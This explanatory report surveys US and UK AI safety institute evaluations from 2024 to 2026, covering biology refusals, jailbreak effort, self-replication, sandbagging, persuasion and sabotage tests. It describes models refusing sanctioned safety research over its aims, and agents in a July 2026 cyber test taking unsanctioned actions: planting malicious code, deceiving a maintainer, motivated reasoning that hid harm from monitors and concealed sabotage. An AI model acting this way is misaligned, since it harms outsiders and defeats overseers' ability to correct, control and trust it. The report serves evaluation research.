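### Biology as a test of refusals

The biology charts in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report show how often models complied when asked a private set of sensitive biological questions, and how much detail they gave. The report doesn't test biological capability. GLM-5.2 complied less often than other Chinese models, but it complied much more often than the American models and gave more detail.

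CAISI measured detail by counting how many relevant keywords from a rubric appeared in each answer. CAISI says the benchmark does not assess accuracy, so an answer with the right vocabulary and a critical error could still score well. The result shows that GLM-5.2 is more willing than American models to discuss sensitive biology, but not whether it could help anyone produce a weapon.

In 2024, US AISI had taken nearly the opposite approach with Claude and o1, testing their skill at legitimate biological research, and neither approach is enough alone.

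The closest thing to a capability test in the GLM-5.2 report is GPQA, a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. This suggests that GLM-5.2's general scientific knowledge is close to the American level, which makes its greater willingness to answer a greater concern. But the report doesn't give a separate score for biology.

The refusal rates also understate how easily someone could misuse the model, because users can remove its refusals, for example with a technique called abliteration. CAISI acknowledged this but did not test any models altered this way. Once the refusals are gone, the model's knowledge matters much more than its original safeguards, and the biology test did not measure that knowledge.

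### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company said it would use the time to test and strengthen its controls.

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on September 17. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. GLM-5.2 had held that position two months earlier.

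Fasano and colleagues, who published their own tests with Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.ai's two-week delay therefore doesn't seem to have produced strong protection. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2 would develop attacks without any jailbreak.

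### The missing censorship results

On August 13, 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick to complain that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He pointed out that the July 2025 AI Action Plan had explicitly directed CAISI to study this subject. He asked for an answer by September 1 on whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship.

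The reports support Khanna's main claim. CAISI published censorship scores in September and December 2025, but none in its reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 that NIST published in July 2026 was about cyber. By the time of the letter, three reports and eight months had passed without new censorship scores.

The phrase "refusal to publish" in his letter goes further than the evidence, because it implies that CAISI had findings to publish, and the reports don't show whether it ran the test on the newer models. The DeepSeek V4 security results show that CAISI sometimes tests a subject months before publishing anything on it, or leaves it out of the model's own report. This suggests only that unpublished censorship results are possible.

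The instruction also calls for publication only "as appropriate", so CAISI could follow it by doing the research and keeping the results private. Khanna presented the instruction as a measure against disinformation and misinformation in general, which is broader than its wording.

A lack of means is an unlikely explanation, because CAISI had an expanded set of questions and had recently published Kimi K2 Thinking's results in four languages, 36 days after that model's release. A shift of attention to cyber is more plausible for the reports from July onward. UK AISI described the jumps in cyber capability by two American models in April 2026 as among the largest it had seen. But this explanation fits the V4 Pro report poorly, because that report has only one cyber benchmark and three in mathematics.

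Khanna also complained about instability at the top of CAISI, and the timing of that instability better fits the omission of censorship tests. In April, the month CAISI tested V4 Pro, Collin Burns lost his post as head after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and the director of NIST took over temporarily. These changes could have led CAISI to drop a politically sensitive test, but they did not stop it from reintroducing hijacking and safeguard tests in July. Neither the V4 Pro report nor the GLM-5.2 report gives a reason for leaving censorship out.

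## The UK's pooled results: chemistry, biology, autonomy and persuasion

UK AISI has also published test results without naming the models, in May 2024 for five models and in a December 2025 report that draws on tests of more than 30. These pooled publications include results on chemistry, self-replication, persuasion and emotional reliance, which the joint reports on Claude and o1 barely cover or leave out.

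### The anonymous results of May 2024

*Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024), posted on May 20, gives results for five language models from major developers under the code names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. According to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, staff ran the tests in April. All five models were already public when tested. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers couldn't tell whether the institute had tested the latest versions.

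The post covers four domains. In chemistry and biology, the models answered more than 600 private questions. Most did about as well as human experts, who answered questions from the same sets with web search and up to an hour for each. The human baseline was small, with only two or three experts in three of the four subject areas. In cyber, the best models solved more than half of a set of challenges for high-school students but made little progress on those for university students. As agents, Purple and Blue completed 20% to 40% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour, and none of the longer ones. In the safeguard tests, simple attacks got four of the models to comply with almost every harmful request within five attempts.

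The color names let readers follow a model from one domain to the next. Green was the easiest model to misuse but not the most capable. It was the most compliant, answering up to 28% of the private harmful questions without any jailbreak. It did worst on the short agent tasks and slightly worse than the experts in science.

Three days before the post came out, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that such tests can't establish whether AI products are safe for people in real conditions, as Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported. UK AISI gave a similar warning in its post and wrote that it had begun studying how AI directly affects users.

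### What the Trends Report covers

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out on December 18, 2025, and covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The institute planned regular editions, but its blog listed no second one as of late November 2026. The institute has instead published updates on single subjects, which have made some of the 2025 figures out of date.

The Trends Report covers six risk domains. The table compares its main results with those of May 2024.

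| Domain | May 2024 | December 2025 | Human comparison in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | Most models level with experts | Up to 60% above experts on written questions | PhD-level experts |
| Cyber | Over half of high-school challenges solved | 50% of apprentice-level tasks completed | Experience a person would need |
| Autonomy | No long tasks completed | Over 40% of hour-long software tasks completed | Experts' estimates of the time needed |
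| Safeguards | Simple attacks worked on all four models tested | Universal jailbreak found for every system | None |
| Loss of control | Not covered | Over 60% success on self-replication tasks | None |
| Effects on society | Not covered | 33% of people surveyed in the UK had used AI for emotional purposes | Varies by study |

The institute had not previously published results on loss of control or effects on society, but its February 2024 policy already listed self-copying and persuasion among the abilities it wanted to test.

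In the Trends Report, UK AISI also used other organizations' data on general capability to estimate that open models lag behind closed ones by four to eight months.

### Chemistry and biology

The question test now had two private sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 questions. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models passed the biology baseline in early 2024, and by 2025 the best exceeded it by about 60%, which works out to a score of about 61%.

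Other tests are closer to laboratory work. In one, models write protocols, or step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and language models grade them from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means the protocol lacks something essential. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and UK AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some could work. In another test, models diagnose what has gone wrong with an experiment. The best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts, who scored 44% in biology. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts on questions that include images, such as a photograph of bacterial colonies in a dish.

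The most important result comes from an uplift study in which non-experts tried to write a protocol for recovering a virus in the laboratory, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because odds differ from probabilities, the increase in the success rate depends on how many people succeeded without a model. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the ratio would imply a success rate of 54% with a model, but if only 5% had, it would imply 20%. UK AISI published the ratio without the success rates, so readers can't tell how many novices wrote a feasible protocol.

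Even so, this is stronger evidence of biological risk than anything in the reports on Claude, o1 or the Chinese models, because it measures what people achieved with a model's help. Its main limit is that it covers writing protocols, which is easier than carrying them out. UK AISI reported only that novices with a model can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rate, and the heavier users may have done better because they were more persistent.

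The models could find DNA sequences in online databases but struggled to put them in the right order to form a complete plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering.

### Cyber and autonomy

In cyber, the best models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% in 2025. (The report's list of milestones defines an apprentice as having less than a year of experience, but its glossary says one to three years.) The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a 36% success rate at this level in November 2024, which fits the trend, although UK AISI may have changed the tasks since. In 2025, UK AISI also tested the first model able to complete any expert-level tasks, which normally require more than ten years of experience.

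A second measure is the length of cyber task that a model can complete half the time. UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling at least every eight months. The lengths are experts' guesses at how long a person would need, so an error in those guesses would shift the whole scale. But in May 2026, UK AISI reported that the length was doubling every few months and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. It has published its later cyber results mostly in reports on named models.

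The Trends Report is less informative about whole attacks. It gives results for only the first three of nine stages in one cyber range, and UK AISI tested each stage separately. Models increasingly passed the easiest stage but rarely the other two. All these scores may be too low. When staff spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

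In UK AISI's headline result on autonomy, the best models went from completing fewer than 5% of software tasks in late 2023 to more than 40% by mid-2025. Each task would take an expert at least an hour and had a clear goal and a clear end, which many real projects lack. As part of its autonomy testing, UK AISI also tested simplified AI research, the ability most relevant to the concern that AI could speed up its own development, but the report shows those results only in a chart.

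### Safeguards

UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. It therefore measured how much effort each jailbreak took, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one model. Jailbreaking another model, released six months later, took more than 7 hours and a new kind of attack, roughly 40 times as much effort.

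This comparison involves only two models, and UK AISI did not say whether they came from the same developer. If they did, the figure shows one company's improvement, but otherwise it may mostly show that one company spends more on safeguards than another. The latter is a serious possibility because UK AISI also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others resisted attack for many hours.

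The best protection was also concentrated in biology, and jailbreaks were often much easier to find for other requests. Open-weight models could be jailbroken as quickly as the least protected closed models. More capable models were not generally more resistant to attack. In UK AISI's comparison, scores on the GPQA science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

### Self-replication and deliberate underperformance

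The loss-of-control tests concern a model that acts against its users' wishes, without a human attacker. UK AISI tracks two abilities that could help a model do this.

The first is self-replication, in which a model makes working copies of itself on other computers. UK AISI's RepliBench benchmark divides this process into four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto the new machines, and keeping it running there. One task requires the model to pass a financial service's identity checks, and another to buy computing power from a cloud provider. The Trends Report uses 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%.

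That doesn't mean a model has a 60% chance of escaping, because the tasks are simplified and a real attempt would need every stage to succeed without anyone noticing. If each of four stages had an independent 60% chance, all four would succeed about 13% of the time. Models were also weakest at the last two stages. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to copy itself without instructions.

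The second ability is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. It matters to every other domain, because a model that deliberately failed a biology test, for example, would look safe. UK AISI confirmed that models can sandbag subtly when told to. To check whether they do it unprompted, it used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of deliberate underperformance. The monitor found none, though in a few cases a model detected that it was being tested and behaved differently.

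The search could only catch a model that wrote down its intention. UK AISI acknowledged this, and found that its detection methods became less accurate on a larger model doing complex work. Drawing on UK AISI's pre-deployment tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A clean result from late 2025 is therefore poor evidence about the models of late 2026. UK AISI now also tests whether agents sabotage work or take unsanctioned action, which gives more direct evidence of their behaviour.

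### Persuasion and emotional reliance

The studies of society mostly collect data from people. In the persuasion study, which Beaumont puts at more than 76,000 participants, people gave their views on political issues before and after talking with a model, and researchers compared the change with that in a control group. Larger models were more persuasive, but extra training aimed at persuasion had a bigger effect than size and let small open models rival much larger ones. The most effective tactic was to fill the conversation with factual claims, but this also made the claims less accurate.

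The Trends Report doesn't compare AI with human persuaders, so it can't show whether a chatbot is more dangerous than a skilled campaigner. A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), made that comparison and found AI more persuasive than human experts in written conversations.

Models that can persuade people don't necessarily mislead them in ordinary use. In a survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters, 32% of chatbot users said they had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In experiments that UK AISI then ran, chatbots increased belief in accurate information and reduced belief in false information by almost the same amount as internet search did. However, the participants were looking for information, and the chatbots were not being used to persuade them.

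UK AISI studied emotional reliance on AI by surveying 2,028 people chosen to match the UK census. A third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. These figures measure use rather than harm. Staff also looked for signs of dependence in a Reddit forum about the companion app CharacterAI. During one outage, posts rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly rate, and many users described anxiety or other symptoms of withdrawal. People who post about an outage are probably among the app's most attached users, so the forum can't show how common dependence is.

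UK AISI also examined more than 1,000 tools that connect AI agents to financial services and found that new ones increasingly let agents carry out transactions by themselves. It did not measure how often anyone used the tools.

### Why effects on society survived the change of name

The institute's new name in February 2025 suggested a narrower program. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, the Center for AI Policy expected the program to cover only harms with a clear perpetrator, such as fraud or cyberattacks. But the program still covered emotional dependence, which has no obvious perpetrator.

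One reason is that the government excluded less than the name implied. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) ruled out bias and freedom of speech because other programs in the department already covered them. He didn't rule out other effects on society, and wrote that the government could not ignore risks from AI models themselves as the technology spread through the economy and society.

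The institute also came to describe these effects as security risks. In its research agenda of May 2025, it promised to focus on severe and widespread harm and on threats to national security. It argued that AI able to manipulate large numbers of people could cause social instability, and that research on human influence would help it understand deception by models and the use of manipulation in cyberattacks. This reasoning fits persuasion better than companionship apps. For those apps, UK AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* argues more broadly that government should study serious harms that others might neglect.

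UK AISI expanded its work on society in 2025, the same year it took "safety" out of its name. Its research agenda describes societal resilience, which includes overreliance on AI and financial instability, as a new activity for that year. The institute was already studying effects on users before the name change, which may explain part of the persuasion work but can't explain the addition of societal resilience.

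### What pooling allows and what it hides

Before the Trends Report, UK AISI had shared its results mainly with government and AI companies. It had withheld its biology findings on Claude and o1, and its 2025 research agenda gave no details of its work on dual-use science. The Trends Report published expert baselines, several years of biology scores and an uplift result.

Pooling probably made the results easier to publish. A high biology score attached to a named model could help an attacker choose which one to use, and could embarrass a company whose cooperation is voluntary. UK AISI itself explains that the report is meant to show trends rather than compare models or developers. Leaving out the names doesn't by itself protect dangerous information, so UK AISI also withheld the details of its high-risk tasks.

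Pooled results can also show how fast AI is advancing, which a report on a single model cannot. But many of the charts show only the best score so far, which can never fall, so they would not show it if a developer released a model with weaker abilities or worse safeguards than its last one. UK AISI also dated models by their first release even when it had tested a later version, which makes some older models look better than they were at release and progress look slower.

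Pooling the results harms accountability most. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) states that UK AISI's findings help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but readers can't check any of those decisions. If a company released a model after learning that a jailbreak could extract reliable help with biological misuse, the Trends Report would not reveal it. Customers also can't avoid the recent systems that basic jailbreaks defeated, and the companies responsible face no public pressure to fix them.

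Readers also can't combine results across domains. A model with expert knowledge of biology is much more worrying if its safeguards fail in 10 minutes than if they hold for 7 hours, but the Trends Report doesn't show which safeguards belong to which model. The color names used in May 2024 let readers match each model's results across domains. Color names would be harder to use in a chart with release dates, because readers could identify the models, but UK AISI could name models once newer ones had replaced them.

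UK AISI published joint reports on Claude and o1 in 2024, and since April 2026 it has published cyber results for named American models while continuing to test new ones before release. This weakens the argument that anonymity is needed to keep developers' cooperation. The case for pooling results is stronger in biology, where a model's name could help an attacker and developers can't fix a dangerous ability as easily as a software flaw.

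## UK tests for sabotage and unsanctioned action by AI agents

The tests described so far mostly measure capability, or what a model could help a person do. UK AISI also tests tendency, or what a model does when it has an opportunity to misbehave and nobody has asked it to. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, a post from November 2025, the institute called this a significantly harder scientific problem. Testers can measure capability by telling a model to do a task, but a model told to misbehave would only be following instructions, so to measure tendency they have to create an opportunity and see what the model does.

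This domain therefore differs from autonomy as the institutes measured it in 2024, by giving agents software and machine learning tasks and counting how many they completed. In its Trends Report, UK AISI still scored autonomy by success at tasks such as simplified AI research and self-replication. A model could do well on all of these tasks without ever acting against its users' wishes.

### Simulated work at an AI company

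*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. AI companies already use models as research assistants, and an assistant that secretly did this work badly, for example by adding subtle bugs to a monitoring tool, could make later models less safe.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Only Opus 4.5 was a pre-release version. UK AISI published the main Claude results and a full case study in November 2025, and the paper version followed in April 2026.

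In each scenario, the model works as a research assistant and has to improve, change or monitor an AI model. The researchers varied four features:

- the aim, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or just better at mathematics;
- the activity, such as writing training data or choosing a monitor;
- whether the research concerns the tested model itself, which could lead to its replacement;
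- whether the model works alone or with a user.

A second model plays the user and invents the output of the tested model's tools, so nothing in the scenario is real. The second model can rewind the conversation and try another approach if the tested model refuses or mentions that it may be in a test.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. A grading model flagged a small share of the transcripts, but staff reviewed a sample of these and judged every transcript in it to be a false alarm. In most of the sample, the tested model had a reasonable justification for doing the task in a less than ideal way.

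### Refusals and awareness of being tested

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to do the research. They objected mainly to its aims, arguing for instance that a model should be able to report wrongdoing when it sees fit. The refusal rate did not differ overall by whether the research concerned the tested model itself.

An open refusal is less dangerous than sabotage because the company can see it and respond. But a model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it. The refusals therefore left less evidence about the scenarios where a model objected most strongly, which may be where sabotage is most likely.

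A model might also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases when it answered directly and 17.1% when it reasoned first, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but this is weak evidence that it didn't detect the test, because the researchers couldn't read its private reasoning.

Souly and colleagues checked how realistic the simulation was by using it to rerun ordinary coding tasks that institute staff had given to Claude. They showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the test. The best model chose correctly 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulated session was a sabotage scenario, however, the models reliably identified it. More realistic simulated tools and users may not solve this problem, because the high-stakes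 subject itself suggests a test.

### The April 2026 update

On April 27, 2026, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported results from an expanded set of 297 scenarios. The institute tested pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and found no spontaneous sabotage by any of them.

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused, so the result is stronger evidence about them than the earlier tests gave about Opus 4.5. But all four models could still tell the scenarios from real use when asked. There were also too few scenarios to rule out rare sabotage. If a model faced each scenario once and the scenarios were independent, finding no sabotage would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, which could mean tens of cases at a company that gives its agents thousands of research tasks.

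The institute added a continuation test. A different model produces a record of work that includes the start of a sabotage attempt. Testers cut the record short and give it to the tested model as its own history. The model can then report and correct the problem or carry on with the sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of test inputs, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

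UK AISI considers this evidence less direct because a model may never inherit another's sabotage in practice, though it could when several models share a project. Mythos Preview was also more likely to hide what it was doing. When it continued sabotage and the earlier record contained reasoning about sabotage, its private reasoning conflicted with what it told the user 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI did not know why.

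Simulations can also exaggerate the danger. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) of Google DeepMind found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated runs, often because they were too eager to play a role or reach a goal. Making the settings more realistic and removing nudges toward misbehavior tended to bring sabotage close to zero.

### The incident of July 2026

In a December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government stated that no model in UK AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behavior. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, agents in one of the institute's cyber tests acted against real people and organizations. The institute disclosed the actions on August 4, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*.

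UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions by AI agents during a test meant to measure capability. Staff were comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. They had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs.

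| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic had already deployed Mythos 5 in June. The model took unsanctioned action in about a fifth of its runs, but that figure is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one agent's single sustained effort. An agent also left public messages and materials that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

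In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and deceive its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. Agents also tried to persuade other people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. OpenAI wrote that its model's activity had put malicious code on the public internet, but that the setup did not work.

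The institute's own choices contributed to the incident. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to conclude that the challenge had no legitimate solution. According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, Anthropic also pointed to the unrestricted internet use and the removal of safeguards. These conditions don't fully explain the behavior, because some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge as intended.

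On July 21, four days before the first of these actions, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The institute therefore had some warning that models would break test rules, but it had not anticipated that agents would direct their efforts at real people.

### Changes to the institute's testing

UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. Within about an hour, staff had ended all the evaluation runs and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. The institute then announced longer-term changes:

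- Staff must justify giving agents internet access, and cyber ranges will have tighter network controls.
- Monitoring will run during each test and be able to flag or block actions outside its scope.
- Designers will assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and limit in advance what it could do.
- Staff will check that each task is correctly specified and that agents can solve it by the intended route.

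UK AISI also began auditing past evaluations for similar behavior and arranged for METR to review the incident independently. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said detection after the fact would not be enough. The institute had relied on after-the-fact detection in July, when the agents were active for three days before anyone noticed.

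### Turning the incident into a test

The incident led UK AISI to build a new test of models' tendency to carry out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target depends on. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent faces a difficult hacking challenge after earlier attempts have failed. The agent appears to have internet access, but another model simulates everything the agent reaches.

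GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which would probably have blocked much of this activity, were off. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates Astra's release to September 3, and UK AISI published its results on September 28. OpenAI's system card used results from an earlier version of the test, so some of the testing probably took place before release.

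Astra tried to deliver malicious code much less often when its instructions were clearer. On the ten scenarios that had most often provoked Astra, it did so in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. In the original version of those scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The only reply was an automated message to proceed using its best judgment, which it treated as permission in 44% of runs.

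*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to eight models. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and, for runs where it stopped short, the main reason found in its private reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
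| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is not fully reassuring, because the model might have gone further if the attack had been easier. A model has to be good at hacking to get far with an unsanctioned attack, so it is hard to separate its capability from its tendency to attempt one.

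Awareness of the test could distort these scores in either direction. In 89% of runs, Astra's reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more often than it would in a real setting. The newer Claude models often raised the possibility that their alignment was being tested, while Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognizing the test.

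### Why Mythos 5 carried on

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated characters. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation. They edited the summary of past work that the agent relied on to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

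Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that continuing would harm a real person. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The model also gave poor reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers' projects do too. Another was that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of it. All the invalid reasons the researchers identified supported the conclusion that let the attack continue.

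The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favored completing tasks over weighing evidence, though they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may miss a harmful action that the model has described as harmless. Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason.

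### Has CAISI published anything comparable?

None of CAISI's reports on named models appears to include a test for sabotage or unsanctioned action, though CAISI may have done such work privately or published it elsewhere. Its hijacking tests measure whether an agent will follow harmful instructions, but those instructions come from an attacker. The closest equivalent is its review of cheating in agent tests, which found that GPT-5 had looked up answers to hacking challenges online. This was unsanctioned, but the review was about the accuracy of test scores rather than harm to outsiders.

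The White House memorandum of October 2024 required US AISI to test whether models might behave maliciously on their own, but the tasks that Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave its successor, CAISI, in 2025 don't mention this. CAISI has published mostly on Chinese models, while the UK sabotage and supply-chain tests cover only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The two institutes' reports therefore contain little evidence on whether agents built on Chinese models would take harmful action unprompted.

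## Cyber-only reports of 2026: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3

In April 2026, three months before the July incident, UK AISI reported a sharp rise in cyber capability. It published evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that month, and in July it worked with CAISI to assess Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Each report covers one model and only the cyber domain, and measures what the model can do rather than what it tends to do.

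### Narrow tasks and cyber ranges

Each of UK AISI's narrow tasks tests a particular skill, such as cryptography or finding software flaws, in a small, self-contained system. The suite had 95 tasks by spring 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. UK AISI still sorted them into the four levels it had used in 2024, from technical non-expert to expert.

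A real attack takes many such skills in sequence, so UK AISI built a cyber range, The Last Ones, that simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from a first survey of the network to complete control of it, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could break in from outside. Each attempt ends when the model finishes or has used 100 million tokens.

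Even a model that completed each step 97% of the time would finish all 32 steps in only 38% of its attempts, assuming the steps were independent. UK AISI therefore also reports the average number of steps completed, which can distinguish between models that never finish.

A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and UK AISI published its results later that month. The institute has since described this work as pre-deployment testing. Deployment here meant a restricted release, because Anthropic considered the model too powerful for general release. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Anthropic still held this position in mid-May.

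UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level narrow tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, finishing it in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

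Three successes in only ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. They do show that the model could carry out the whole attack without human help.

UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the test range had no security staff or defensive software, and the model paid no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. With a 30% success rate and no such penalty, an attacker who could try five times would succeed at least once about 83% of the time, but on a real network the first failed attempt might alert the defenders.

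Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in mid-May, reported that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. UK AISI noted that capability can jump notably without a new model release. A report on a pre-release version can therefore understate the capabilities of the version the developer eventually deploys, as probably happened with o1 in 2024.

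### GPT-5.5

The timing of the tests is clearer for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), dated April 23, describes UK AISI's tests as pre-deployment. The institute had access to a version representative of the launch model and another that refused fewer cyber requests. Its own report was out by April 30, when the software developer Simon Willison linked to it. Willison (2026) noted that, unlike Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 was already available to anyone.

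The ranking of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on expert tasks depends on the document, because the published scores differ. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 66.7% of single attempts according to OpenAI's system card, but 71.4% according to Digital Watch's summary of the UK report. Mythos Preview scored 73% in its own report and 68.6% in the later one.

UK AISI judged that GPT-5.5's lead on narrow tasks was within the margin of error. The percentages in its report are consistent with five attempts at each of 21 expert tasks, in which case the lead would be three attempts out of 105.

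GPT-5.5's results on The Last Ones also differ between reports. It finished in one of ten attempts in the system card, two of ten in the UK report and three of ten in the May update. Repeated runs or a different version of the model could explain the rise, but with only ten attempts in each result, all three are also consistent with the same underlying success rate.

These discrepancies don't affect the main finding that two companies' models had reached about the same level within weeks of each other. UK AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not specific to one model family. It added that further increases could follow quickly if hacking skill comes from general progress in reasoning, programming and autonomy.

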